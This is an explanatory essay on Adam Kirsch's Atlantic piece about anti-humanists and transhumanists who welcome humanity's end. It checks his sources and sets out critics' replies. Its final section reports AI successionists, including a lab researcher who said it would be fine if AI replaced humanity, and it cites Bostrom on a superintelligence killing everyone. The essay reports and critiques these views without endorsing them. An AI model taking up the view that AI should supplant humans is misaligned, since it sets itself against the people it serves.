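# Adam Kirsch's Atlantic essay "The People Cheering for Humanity's End"

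## What does the essay argue?

The American poet and literary critic Adam Kirsch published *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* in The Atlantic's January/February 2023 issue. The essay describes two groups of thinkers who mostly want nothing to do with each other. Environmental pessimists have concluded that the planet would be better off without us, while transhumanists expect technology to produce beings that will take our place. Kirsch argues that both groups believe humanity's reign on Earth is about to end and that we should welcome this, a view he calls "the revolt against humanity."

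Kirsch was born in 1976, has published four collections of poetry and works as an editor at the Wall Street Journal's weekend Review section. He approaches the subject through books, and most of his evidence is quotation. He told Templeton Ideas that he got the idea of writing about it during the pandemic, when he noticed how much of his work and life could go on without his body being anywhere in particular.

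The essay adapts Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity: Imagining a Future Without Us*, which Columbia Global Reports published in January 2023 and which runs to about a hundred pages. The print version was headlined "The End of Us" and appeared in an issue themed "Notes From the Apocalypse". The online version was out by 29 December 2022, when a Patheos blog post, *Is it the end of us?* (2022), quoted it at length under its web title. On 19 January 2023 The American Scholar published a companion extract from the book, *The End Is Only the Beginning*, on transhumanism. Kirsch returned to the theme in another Atlantic essay, *Apocalypse, Constantly* (2025), about how successive generations have lived with the fear of extinction.

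### Kirsch's terms

The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present age, in which human activity shapes the whole planet. Kirsch takes his definition from the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy, who wrote in *After Nature* (2015) that nature no longer "stands apart from human beings". For example, plastic lies on the ocean floor and the ozone layer has thinned. Kirsch thinks even natural selection has changed its meaning, since the species that survive are now the ones people find useful.

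Kirsch coined the term "Anthropocene anti-humanism" (spelled "antihumanism" in his book) for the view that humanity's destruction of nature makes its disappearance deserved and welcome. He separates it from ordinary environmentalism, which he calls meliorist because it tries to make things better for both people and other species. His example of a meliorist is Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* helped start the modern environmental movement. She objected to how people used pesticides but never denied their right to use them. Anti-humanists have given up on reform and believe that humanity is certain to destroy itself and deserves to.

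Transhumanism is the view that technology should carry us beyond present human limits. Kirsch thinks it aims for intelligent beings who are no longer Homo sapiens, though many transhumanists define it more broadly. In the American Scholar extract, he traces the school of thought to the 1980s and quotes its 1998 Declaration, in which about twenty scientists and writers called for an end to aging, "involuntary suffering" and our confinement to Earth.

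A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans that is no longer human in body or mind. In the extract, Kirsch uses the word for the successors who transhumanists hope will keep whatever is best in us. He uses it more loosely in the Atlantic essay, where "the post-human future" covers both a planet left to the animals and one run by machines. His publisher, Nicholas Lemann, broadens the term further in a letter introducing *The Revolt Against Humanity*, using "posthumanism" as the common name for antihumanism and transhumanism.

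### The argument in eight steps

Kirsch moves between a film, some news and a good deal of philosophy rather than arranging the essay as a proof. The steps below put his reasoning in order. His central claim is the fifth step, though he states it near the beginning of the essay.

1. The "end of man" used to mean the end of an idea, and the new thinkers mean the species. Kirsch opens with the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote in *The Order of Things* (1966) that man is a recent invention and perhaps a short-lived one. Foucault was talking about a concept. In his account the modern notion of "man" took shape in the eighteenth century, along with new ways of thinking about biology, society and language, and some other notion would eventually replace it. His image for this was a face drawn in the sand, which the sea wipes away. Foucault found the thought a relief, because if our picture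 of ourselves isn't fixed then we can draw a better one. But somebody has to be there to draw it. According to Kirsch, even the most radical thinkers of the twentieth century stopped short at the actual extinction of Homo sapiens. The people he is writing about go on past that point.

2. If ordinary flourishing destroys nature, human flourishing is no longer simply good. Nuclear war, the great fear since the late 1940s, would come from hatred and violence, which everybody already counts as vices. Ecological ruin comes from things we approve of, such as prosperity, comfort and having children. Kirsch puts the point in biblical terms. "Thou shalt not kill" and "Be fruitful and multiply" used to go together without trouble, but if every additional person uses up what other species and later generations need, then multiplying begins to look like a kind of killing. Humanity now seems to be an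 outside force that has usurped nature, where science and religion had each in their own way made it a part of nature or creation. Kirsch thinks secular people lose something else here too. Nature had been doing one of God's old jobs, as a thing wholly unlike ourselves that could humble us, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben was already mourning that idea of nature in *The End of Nature* (1989). Offered a world without nature or a world without people, the most radical anti-humanists choose the second. Kirsch's main witness is David Benatar, a philosopher of antinatalism (the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence), who sees nothing to regret in our absence.

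3. For transhumanists minds matter, but they need not be human minds. We are the only intelligent species anyone knows of, so if we die out too early there may be no more thinking anywhere. Kirsch gives this as the reason transhumanists care about existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold. What they want to save is the mind, however, and they regard a mind as a pattern of information. Patterns can move from one material to another. Suppose a scanner recorded the state of every synapse in your brain and a computer then ran the record. On this view the result would still be you, in silicon instead of neurons. And if silicon can hold a mind, a mind could also begin there, as an artificial intelligence that keeps improving its own design until it is more capable than all of us together. The ambition reaches as far as turning all the matter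 and energy we could ever get to into computing material. Kirsch cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that such a computer could manage at least 10^85 operations a second, when the fastest supercomputer of 2020 managed around 10^17. Against minds on that scale, Kirsch says, we would have to explain why human goals deserve to win. Perhaps a world run by nonhuman minds would have less cruelty and waste in it.

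4. The camps differ over whether a universe without consciousness has meaning. Kirsch calls this the central difference between them. The ordinary humanist intuition is that things might go on happening after we are gone, but pointlessly, like a show with nobody watching. Anti-humanists put this down to vanity, and hold that the world does not need a spectator in order to mean something. Transhumanists agree with the humanists that a spectator is necessary and don't much mind who it is. An AI, with no violence or hatred in its past, might appreciate creation more than we do.

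5. Both picture worlds from which we have "rightfully" disappeared. There is plenty of variety inside each camp. Some anti-humanists look forward to extinction, while others expect a few survivors among the ruins of civilization. Some transhumanists think people will re-engineer themselves into something new, and others are waiting, hopefully or nervously, for a superior AI that may rank us with the animals or get rid of us. The first camp longs for the balance that existed before humans came along, and the second wants to be free of nature's limits altogether. Kirsch compares them through the story of Eden. For anti-humanists reason is the serpent that had us thrown out, and for transhumanists it is the only road back. The weight of his claim falls on the word "rightfully". Plenty of people expect humanity to end someday, and almost all of them would like to put the day off. Kirsch's two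 camps think the ending would be just.

6. A prophecy can change history without coming true. Kirsch expects some readers to shrug at all this, since nobody can check a forecast about the end of the species. He answers with the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus tells his followers that some of them will live to see him come in his kingdom. They did not, at least in any straightforward sense, and the promise changed the world anyway. Kirsch names Christianity and Communism as movements that grew out of unfulfilled prophecies. He puts the revolt against humanity in the same category, while granting that it is nowhere near the same size and may never be. For his purposes, then, it doesn't much matter whether the climate pessimists or the AI enthusiasts have their forecasts right.

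7. Giving up our existence offers secular people a moral purpose. This is why Kirsch thinks the idea will spread. Many people trust science and reason and still want an absolute moral command, which science doesn't issue. The revolt against humanity supplies one. We can make the planet better, maybe even the universe, on condition that we as a species give up our place in it. Kirsch calls this answer "immanent", meaning that it makes no appeal to a God or a life beyond this one. He explained the psychology to Templeton Ideas in an interview about the book. People create value through sacrifice, he said, because the amount they are willing to give up shows how much they care about the thing they give it up for. If what we value is nature, then giving up ourselves would be the largest proof available. He called the outlook "a post-religious religion".

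8. The camps may therefore end up as political allies. Both ask for drastic self-limitation, whether by letting civilization go, by having no children or by making way for machines. From this Kirsch infers that they will often find themselves on the same side in future struggles. He gives no example of such a struggle in the essay, but he did give one in the Templeton interview. Many governments are worried about falling birth rates and are trying to raise them, usually without success. Kirsch could imagine people from both camps replying that 70 million humans would be better than 7 billion, since that would be enough to do everything humans need to do and the planet would have far less to carry.

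### The film and the protests

Before discussing the philosophers, Kirsch describes two scenes in London, one fictional and one real. The first comes from *Children of Men*, Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film loosely based on a novel by P. D. James. In 2027, customers in a café are watching a news report that someone in Buenos Aires has killed the youngest person on Earth, who was eighteen. Humans became infertile in 2009, and nobody knows why. Moments later, a terrorist bomb destroys the café. The customers could have expected to live out normal lives, but their society is breaking down because there will be nobody after them. Kirsch uses the film to show what the prospect of extinction might do to people long before it happens.

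Kirsch then turns to October 2019, when activists associated with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, blocked commuter trains in London at rush hour. At one Underground station, a crowd dragged a protester off the roof of a train and beat them. Smaller protests followed at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, on Wall Street and at the South Australian parliament. The group is nonviolent in principle and stages mock "die-ins" to make the public take human extinction seriously. Roger Hallam, one of its founders, talks of "extinction" and "genocide", and Kirsch says such language is now common in environmental debate. He quotes the journalist David Wallace-Wells, whose *The Uninhabitable Earth* (2019) treats climate change as an entirely new kind of danger.

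Kirsch uses the Extinction Rebellion protests to move from science fiction to the news, and then to the second step of his argument, where the danger comes from ordinary human wants. The group is trying to prevent the catastrophe, and Kirsch cites it to show how familiar the expectation of extinction has become, not that people welcome it. The philosopher David E. Cooper makes the same distinction in *A World Beyond Us* (2023), his review of Kirsch's book. He says that environmental activists resist the doom they predict, while anti-humanists celebrate it.

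### What the book adds

Most of the published criticism responds to Kirsch's book, which discusses more people than the essay does. The book has two halves, one for each camp. Ian James Kidd counts six chapters in his review for Philosophy Now, *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*. Several of the anti-humanists whom reviewers discuss at length do not appear in the essay.

The bluntest is Patricia MacCormack, an Australian philosopher and author of *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020). She wants everyone to stop having children so that humanity ends "actually as a species", a phrase Mark O'Connell quotes in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books.

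The Dark Mountain Project is a loose alliance of artists and writers who think environmentalism has failed and civilization is ending. Paul Kingsnorth and Dougald Hine wrote its 2009 manifesto. Kirsch mentions "would-be hermits" among the rebels without naming any. He probably means people like Kingsnorth, who writes of wanting to escape the world that people have built.

Object-oriented ontology, a school of philosophy associated with Graham Harman and Timothy Morton, holds that human beings are objects among other objects and that every object has an inner side nothing else can fully know. In Kirsch's argument, it provides theoretical support for the anti-humanist side of the fourth step. Charles Rubin explains the connection in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, his review of Kirsch's book in The New Atlantis. If a rock has some sort of inwardness, then only our sort vanishes when we do,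 and we can face our disappearance more calmly.

In the book, Kirsch says more about who might take up the revolt as a political cause. David Randall's review, *Trans Antihumanism* (2023), quotes a passage about secular people who believe that their superior rationality makes them better stewards. Kirsch expects them to be the natural supporters of "a biopolitics of limit and transformation". Biopolitics is Foucault's term for governing people as living populations, with their births, deaths and health. The birth-rate example from the interview is a case of it.

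The essay's passage on sacrifice comes almost word for word from the book's last chapter, "The Sphere of Spiritual Warfare", and supplies much of the seventh and eighth steps. Kirsch left out the part where he asks what humanists could say in reply, and the book's final sentence, in which he hopes that "we" will not be unlucky enough to belong to the last generation.

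## Do the people it names want humanity to end?

Much of Kirsch's evidence is quotation, so his argument depends a good deal on whether the people he quotes hold the view he attributes to them. On the environmental side they are David Benatar, Roger Hallam, David Wallace-Wells and Bill McKibben. On the transhumanist side they are Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, both philosophers at Oxford when they wrote the works he uses; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and bestselling futurist; Randal Koene, a Dutch neuroscientist; and Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian. Kirsch also quotes Foucault, Rachel Carson and Jedediah Purdy for background, but he doesn't count them among the rebels.

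The word "cheering" comes from the headline, and magazine editors usually write the headlines. In the essay, Kirsch himself uses "welcome", which is milder but still ambiguous. Someone who welcomes humanity's end might want people to die out and leave no successors, or might be glad for our descendants to change, over a very long time, until nobody would call them Homo sapiens. Most readers will take the title to mean that we all die.

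| Figure | What Kirsch quotes or reports | What the author argues | Does the author welcome humanity's end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benatar | Someday "there will be no people", as there should be | Coming into existence always harms the person who is born | Yes, if people stop having children |
| Hallam | Climate change as "extinction" and "genocide" | People must act at once to stop it | No |
| Wallace-Wells | Climate change as a new category of threat | Warming could be catastrophic, and people can still limit it | No |
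| McKibben | The idea of an independent nature is dying | People should restrain themselves | No |
| Bostrom | Types of existential risk; a universe of computers | Preventing existential catastrophe comes first | No, but he hopes people will become posthuman |
| Ord | Humanity could bring other worlds to life | We must survive our own technology to reach our potential | No, but he expects us to become something else |
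| Kurzweil | Even "dumb" matter will become intelligent | People will merge with machines and escape death | Only the end of our biological limits |
| Koene | Minds can run on different hardware | Uploading could let people outlive their bodies | No |
| Harari | "Dataism", a new religion of data | He describes the creed and doubts it | No |

### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar, a South African philosopher, is the only person in the essay who plainly thinks there should be no more people. Kirsch quotes him fairly, from *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), but the book's main argument is about suffering, not the state of the planet.

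Benatar starts by comparing two situations. In one, a person exists and has some pain, which is bad, and some pleasure, which is good. In the other, that person never exists and has neither. Benatar says that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is there to miss it.

Benatar thinks never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain, because the absence of pain is good and its presence is bad. He thinks existing has no real advantage when it comes to pleasure, because a person who was never born isn't missing out on anything. So by his argument, never existing is better however happy the life would have been, provided there was some pain in it. Even a blissful life with a single pinprick would be a harm to the person living it, though a very small one.

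Benatar defends this claim by arguing that it explains things most of us already believe. We think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly, but we don't think we have a duty to have a child who would be happy. We feel sorry for people suffering on a distant island, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty one.

Critics can reply that Benatar uses two different rules. If the absence of pleasure is bad only when there is a person to miss it, then the absence of pain should be good only when there is a person to be spared. In that case, never existing is neither better nor worse for anybody. He thinks this rule can't explain our judgements about the children and the island. But the case of the children has another explanation, which is that our duty not to harm people is stronger than our duty to benefit them.

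Benatar also argues that our lives are much worse than we think. Mark O'Connell, reviewing Kirsch's book in The New York Review of Books, takes this to be Benatar's central contention. He quotes Benatar asking how often anyone feels neither too hot nor too cold, and jokes that he can always put on a sweater. His reply doesn't address the asymmetry argument, which needs only some pain in every life, even if pleasure outweighs it.

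Benatar accepts that his reasoning applies to every creature that can suffer, so a planet of wolves and deer would be worse than a planet of rocks. This view is very different from that of Kirsch's anti-humanists, who want to restore the natural balance. O'Connell also notices the poor fit, and says Kirsch includes Benatar because Benatar thinks the universe would lose nothing of value without us. Kirsch's choice does have some support in *Debating Procreation* (2015), written with David Wasserman, where Benatar added a "misanthropic" argument against having children, based on the harm people do to one another, to animals and to the environment. Kirsch quotes only Benatar's earlier book.

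Benatar wants humanity to end through people not having children. He does not want anyone killed, because he separates whether a life is worth starting from whether it is worth continuing, and he thinks people who already exist have an interest in going on. He admits that the last generation would have a hard time.

### The environmentalists who sound the alarm

Extinction Rebellion is named for its opposition to extinction. Hallam uses "genocide" as an accusation, and people usually oppose what they call genocide.

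The line Kirsch takes from Wallace-Wells's *The Uninhabitable Earth* is about how bad climate change could be, and doesn't suggest that we deserve it. Wallace-Wells had a daughter while working on the book, and he writes in it that he is excited about what she and her generation will see and do, which no antinatalist would say.

McKibben is an even odder example of a revolt against humanity. After *The End of Nature* he spent decades campaigning to limit climate change. He did argue for smaller families in *Maybe One* (1998), but not for an end to having children. *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003) argues against genetic engineering and other technologies that might carry us past being human. If McKibben belongs anywhere in Kirsch's scheme, he belongs among the opponents of both camps.

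Kirsch doesn't say that any of these three welcomes extinction, though a hurried reader could easily miss that under the headline. He defines Anthropocene anti-humanism by its revulsion at what we have done to nature, but the only person he quotes who wants us gone is Benatar, whose argument in the book Kirsch quotes is based on suffering.

Patricia MacCormack would have been a better example for Kirsch to use. She fits the definition exactly, but she appears in his book and not in the essay. She calls human extinction "the most life-affirming event that could liberate the natural world from oppression", a line O'Connell quotes in The New York Review of Books.

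### Bostrom's four kinds of catastrophe

On the transhumanist side, the title has to survive the fact that two of Kirsch's main witnesses are known for trying to prevent human extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted existential risks into four categories:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- **Crunches:** human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
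- **Shrieks:** a posthuman world does arrive, but it realizes only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, one uploaded mind might seize power and shape everything to its own taste.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually, irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps hardly any of what it could have had.

Kirsch describes bangs correctly but gets whimpers wrong. In The Atlantic he says that in a whimper humanity survives but achieves very little, "for instance, because we use up our planet's resources too rapidly." Bostrom lists that danger under crunches. He worries that another disaster might destroy our technology after we have burned the easy coal and oil, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild. A whimper can't begin until there is a posthuman civilization, and the paper's two main examples are evolution slowly eroding our values and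 a hostile alien civilization. Bostrom does mention colonists burning up the "cosmic commons" in a race to spread, but that is very different from using up our own planet's resources.

This is a small mistake, and getting it right would have helped Kirsch. In a crunch, human beings go on living, perhaps for a very long time, and the catastrophe is that they never turn into anything else. One of the causes Bostrom lists is that the technology might prove too difficult. So if our species carried on for another million years and never got past being human, he would have counted it as an existential disaster, though plenty of people would call it a success. Bostrom's definition is far better evidence for Kirsch's thesis than anything about natural resources.

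The paper also contains evidence against the thesis. Bostrom considers the possibility that people might stop reproducing, as Benatar and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement would like. He thinks this very unlikely, but he counts it as an existential risk if the people who did it were mistaken about life being bad. He also lists a badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, and he wrote the paper in the hope that people would reduce it.

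### The 10^85 operations

The "cosmic endowment" is all the matter and energy our descendants could ever reach. It is limited because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of range. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* puts it at about 4 × 10^20 stars. Bostrom defines "computronium" as matter arranged in the best possible way for computing, as quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*. Kirsch's figure of 10^85 operations "a second" comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

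In the book, 10^85 is a total over the lifetimes of the stars. Bostrom gets there by surrounding stars with solar collectors and using the energy to run computers:

1. One star could power about 10^47 operations a second.
2. There are roughly 10^20 stars within reach, so together they could power about 10^67 operations a second.
3. A typical star keeps shining for about 10^18 seconds, or some 30 billion years. Multiplying 10^67 by 10^18 gives 10^85 operations.

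Bostrom's next step confirms this reading. In a passage that a reader copied into *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), he supposes that the computers run emulations of human brains. One emulation needs about 10^18 operations a second, and a hundred years is about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so a hundred-year life takes roughly 10^27 operations. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives. This can be the total number of lives there could ever be only if 10^85 is the total number of operations there could ever be. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, also treats the 10^58 lives as a total for the entire future.

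Kirsch's rate is therefore too high by a factor of 10^18 (a billion billion). The error doesn't affect his argument, because the correct rate, 10^67, is still about 10^50 times the speed of the supercomputer he compares it with. The estimates are also very rough. Arbital assumes 10^42 operations a second for each star, which would reduce the combined rate to about 4 × 10^62.

Bostrom's use of the number matters more than the slip. Kirsch cites it to show how far transhumanist ambitions have moved beyond anything human, but Bostrom is counting human lives, which he imagines as "rich and happy". His point is that those people will never exist if we go extinct early. That is nearly the opposite of cheering for humanity's end, as long as an emulated human being is still a human being.

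### Uploading and patternism

Kirsch describes scanning a brain and copying it to a computer, which is usually called mind uploading. Bostrom says that a successful upload would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. But uploading would save your life only if the result were also you. Kurzweil thinks it would be, because he is a "patternist", someone who regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past the rocks in a stream, which stays even though the water changes from moment to moment.

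Koene's term for the same idea is "Substrate-Independent Minds". In the passage Kirsch quotes, he looks forward to people keeping backups of their identity and memories. The idea attracts him because you wouldn't have to die. Kurzweil also wants to avoid death. The American Scholar extract quotes him saying that he took 250 supplements a day in the hope of living until the technology was ready.

Patternism faces a serious objection. If a computer can run one copy of your mind, it can run two, and they can't both be you. Perhaps neither is, and you died in the scanner. If so, a civilization that uploaded everybody would have killed everybody, and the copies would wrongly believe they had survived. Humanity would have ended by mistake. Koene and Kurzweil want people to live, but their critics think they are wrong about what living requires.

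Kurzweil comes closer to Kirsch's description than Koene does. He predicts that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of our intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human mind, which would leave the biological part little to do. Yet he calls both parts "our" intelligence. In the passage quoted in The American Scholar, he says what will stay human is our drive to reach beyond our present limits.

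Harari doesn't belong on the list of enthusiasts. Kirsch uses his account of "Dataism", in which humans are destined to merge into a godlike system of data processing, to help explain Kurzweil, and says that Harari is highly skeptical of the idea.

### Can Ord and Bostrom fit the title?

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is about how to keep humanity from destroying itself. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and he wants us to reduce it.

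Bostrom is just as clear in *Superintelligence*, where he calls the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal and secular point of view. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* also includes his discussion of whether a superintelligence might sacrifice all human life for some greater good. He finds the idea unappealing, and points out that the machine could do nearly as much good if it left us the Milky Way and used the hundred billion other galaxies.

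Kirsch has a good answer to this, which is that you can oppose early extinction and still accept that something else will take humanity's place. He writes in the essay that transhumanists worry we will disappear too soon, "before we have managed to invent our successors." In The American Scholar he says that they expect us to disappear "by climbing instead of falling", and his quotations support this. Ord writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today", and that he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because we are Homo sapiens. The transhumanist philosopher Max More says that human nature has no claim on our allegiance.

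The same attitude appears in more technical writing. Newberry measures the future in "human-life-equivalents", and explains in a footnote that "human lives" will plausibly stop being a relevant unit over long enough periods. Natural selection alone might make it irrelevant. Mammal species typically last between one and ten million years, so anyone who thinks about the next trillion years has to expect our descendants to be different from us, with or without genetic engineering. Kirsch's observation is therefore more widely true, but what he describes sounds less like a revolt.

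Kirsch is right that Ord and Bostrom don't insist on a future that belongs to Homo sapiens, but they can accept humanity changing without wanting it to end. A parent can likewise be terrified of a child dying and still look forward to the child growing up. The title of Bostrom's 2006 essay, "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", also compares becoming posthuman to growing up. The essay asks readers to imagine their own 170th birthday, so the posthuman it describes is someone who used to be human and is still alive.

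The comparison fails if the successors are machines that were never human. Kirsch raises this possibility when he suggests that a world run by nonhuman minds might be "morally preferable in the end", but he doesn't attribute the thought to anyone. AI successionists do hold this view, but they don't appear in the essay. Bostrom, whom Kirsch quotes immediately beforehand, worries about humanity being "deposed".

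## Are anti-humanism and transhumanism one revolt?

Kirsch ends his essay by claiming that the "essential similarity" between anti-humanists and transhumanists is their readiness for sacrifice. Anti-humanists would make the sacrifice out of compassion for nature, and transhumanists out of love of knowledge and the hope of "cosmic dominion". Discussing his book on the podcast of City Journal, an American magazine, he said more bluntly that the two schools agree that Homo sapiens is stuck and that the solution "is to get rid of us."

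Charles Rubin had made the comparison almost thirty years earlier. In The New Atlantis, he recalls his book *The Green Crusade* (1994), which discussed deep ecology, a movement that wanted people to live within nature with much less technology. The deep ecologist Bill Devall wondered whether Sasquatch might represent "a more mature kind of human". Rubin wrote that this world of Sasquatch and the transhumanists' world of robots were "two sides of the same coin". Randall also accepts the pairing, calling the camps "twin, complementary movements".

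Other reviewers of Kirsch's book think he overstates the likeness between the two movements, and most of their objections also apply to the essay.

### Wicked or immature?

Cooper thinks Kirsch exaggerates how close the camps are. Anti-humanists condemn humanity morally, as greedy, selfish and short-sighted. Transhumanists need only think we are immature, much as Kant thought people before the Enlightenment were governed by superstition and convention but were not evil. Cooper adds that transhumanists have a practical reason not to condemn humanity, because if humans are as awful as anti-humanists say, we should fear any successors humans design.

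Kirsch could reply that the camps can want the same outcome without agreeing about what is wrong with us. Two parents might vote to close a school, one because the teachers are cruel and the other because the building is too small. He could also say that some transhumanist complaints are moral. As Kidd summarizes the book, Ord thinks humanity has great power without the moral capacity to handle it wisely. But Ord wants us to acquire that capacity, which suggests that he wants to improve humanity rather than end it, much as the second parent wants a bigger school.

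Mark O'Connell, who has written a book about transhumanism, makes a related objection in The New York Review of Books. He argues that transhumanists want to force humanity "into overdrive" rather than abolish it, and that few things are more human than wanting to transcend the human condition. They like to cite the Renaissance writer Pico della Mirandola, who imagined God telling man to fashion himself into any shape he preferred. By this standard, anyone with a pacemaker or glasses has already started to refashion themselves. But O'Connell concedes that the movement's more fervent members are apocalyptic, which gives Kirsch a reply. A person wearing glasses is still a person, but if Kurzweil's predictions came true, the biological part of our minds would hardly count, and a long series of small improvements might not leave a human being at the end.

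O'Connell also says that Kirsch stretches his category "to the point of structural fragility". The object-oriented philosophers, for example, are antihuman only in the sense that Buddhism is, because it denies an unchanging self. Kirsch even treats the success of *The Overstory* (2018), a novel by Richard Powers in which some characters value trees above people, as a sign that readers are embracing antihumanism. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the essay, which leaves out both the novel and the philosophers.

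Kidd has a similar worry that it is unclear whether humankind is supposed to end or only certain ways of living. For example, in *This Civilization is Finished*, the British philosopher Rupert Read means our consumerist, carbon-burning civilization, and he thinks a better one might follow. The revolt is much smaller without the people who only want to end industrial society and the people who only want to live longer.

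Rubin attacks the idea of sacrifice that the "essential similarity" rests on. Kurzweil promises immortality and sexual pleasures nobody has ever known. Rubin says transhumanists are selling individual empowerment, so it is a stretch to associate them with self-sacrifice. He is right about Kurzweil, who takes supplements in order not to die. Kirsch needed transhumanists who would accept their own disappearance, but his essay doesn't quote any.

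### Ćirković's case against the symmetry

Milan Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer who defends transhumanism, makes the most thorough attack on the comparison. His *The penalty of Adams* (2026) reviews Kirsch's book alongside Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), a polemic against Silicon Valley's plans for the future. Ćirković is savage about Becker but calls Kirsch "a sincere investigator". He thinks Kirsch is largely right about the environmental extremists but wrong to group transhumanists with them.

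Ćirković's main argument is biological. He says Kirsch assumes that older forms of life must disappear when a more advanced one appears. But microbes that breathe oxygen did not wipe out the microbes that live without it, and bacteria gained more places to live when cells with nuclei evolved. Many species still reproduce without sex, and birds and lizards remained abundant after mammals spread. Ordinary humans might likewise live alongside posthumans. Even if everybody eventually changed beyond recognition, our successors could keep our values. Ćirković thinks many people who fear extermination by AI make the same mistake as Kirsch, and he quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who regards future AIs as our descendants rather than competing aliens.

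The examples don't prove as much as Ćirković wants. Bacteria, birds and lizards are enormous groups, and a group can prosper while many species within it die out. Humanity is a single species, so the fate of other human species is a closer comparison. Homo sapiens once shared the Earth with Neanderthals, Denisovans and the very small people of the Indonesian island of Flores, all of whom are now extinct. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of our ancestors' spread through Europe. Scientists still argue about how much our ancestors were responsible, since Neanderthal populations were small and the climate was unstable. Neanderthals survive only in the small amount of their DNA that most people alive today carry.

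Many large mammals also died out as humans spread around the world, including mammoths, ground sloths and Australia's giant marsupials. Climate probably contributed, but hunting is a leading explanation for many of the losses. Ćirković's survivors tend to live where the newcomers don't compete with them. Microbes that can't tolerate oxygen, for instance, live in places like deep mud and animals' guts. He is right that no law of evolution requires posthumans to eliminate us, but whether they did would depend on whether they wanted the things we need, and we can't learn that from his examples.

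Ćirković also says that most living transhumanists do not regard the extinction of ordinary humans as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He cites no survey, though the claim fits what Ord, Bostrom and Koene have written. But his definition of transhumanism is very broad. In a footnote he includes any thought or action which assumes that the human condition "can be rationally improved through knowledge-based problem solving". That covers vaccines and sewers, and it would make Rachel Carson a transhumanist. Kirsch uses the word far more narrowly, so we can learn very little about the transhumanists he means from the views of everyone who fits Ćirković's definition.

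The same definition affects how Ćirković pictures the dispute, as a triangle with transhumanism and Kirsch's humanism close together and anti-humanism far from both. If transhumanism includes nearly everyone who believes in progress, it was bound to be close to humanism. He also makes the symmetry between transhumanism and anti-humanism look sillier than it is by reporting that both camps supposedly want civilization to collapse in order to restore "the sovereignty of nature". Rubin quotes the same sentence from Kirsch's book and attributes the view only to the environmentalists, which makes far more sense.

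His argument about choice is better. Extinction prevents any later decision. If people regret enhancing themselves, they or others may still be able to do something about it, whereas nobody is left to reconsider if everyone stops having children. This is a real difference between Benatar's future and Kurzweil's. The difference matters less if machines replace us, because the machines would then make the later choices. The argument also doesn't apply to anti-humanists who expect survivors after the collapse of civilization.

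Finally, Ćirković thinks that "mere humanism", his name for Kirsch's position between the camps, is unstable. If everyone agreed tomorrow to stay as we are, would they have to ban advanced AI research and space settlement, or re-educate the people who want civilization to collapse? How would a liberal society that values privacy cope with a fanatic who had a weapon of mass destruction? Evolution would continue anyway, and future people would have had no say in the decision. Ćirković concludes that the only real alternatives are anti-humanism and transhumanism.

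These are fair questions for humanists, but the one about the fanatic is just as hard for transhumanists, whose technology might give the fanatic more means to do harm. Ćirković's definition already counts a humanist who wants to cure diseases as a transhumanist, so naturally he finds little room for a middle position.

### The AI successionists

AI successionists think that AI should inherit the world from humanity, even if humans die out. They fit Kirsch's description much better than the transhumanists he quotes, and they have become more visible since he wrote. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, invited about 100 people to a $30 million mansion in San Francisco for a symposium called "Worthy Successor". According to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful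 and wise that we would "gladly prefer" it to determine the future of life. He said he held the event because people at the big AI labs know their work is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to talk about it, as repeated in Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*.

Faggella held another symposium that September, at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that humanity is a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and may not be the best carrier for it. He suggested that if AI could spread the flame much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, we should let it. The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him this was probably the only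 room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel it would be okay if no humans survived, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on something of the human spirit. Others were less extreme. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make it through. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) interviewed Faggella about the two traits a worthy successor should have and which kinds of succession to avoid.

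Samuel traces successionism back at least to 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The idea therefore predates Kirsch's essay, and he could have quoted its supporters when he suggested that a world of nonhuman minds might be morally preferable. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price has since called such people the "cheerful apocalyptics".

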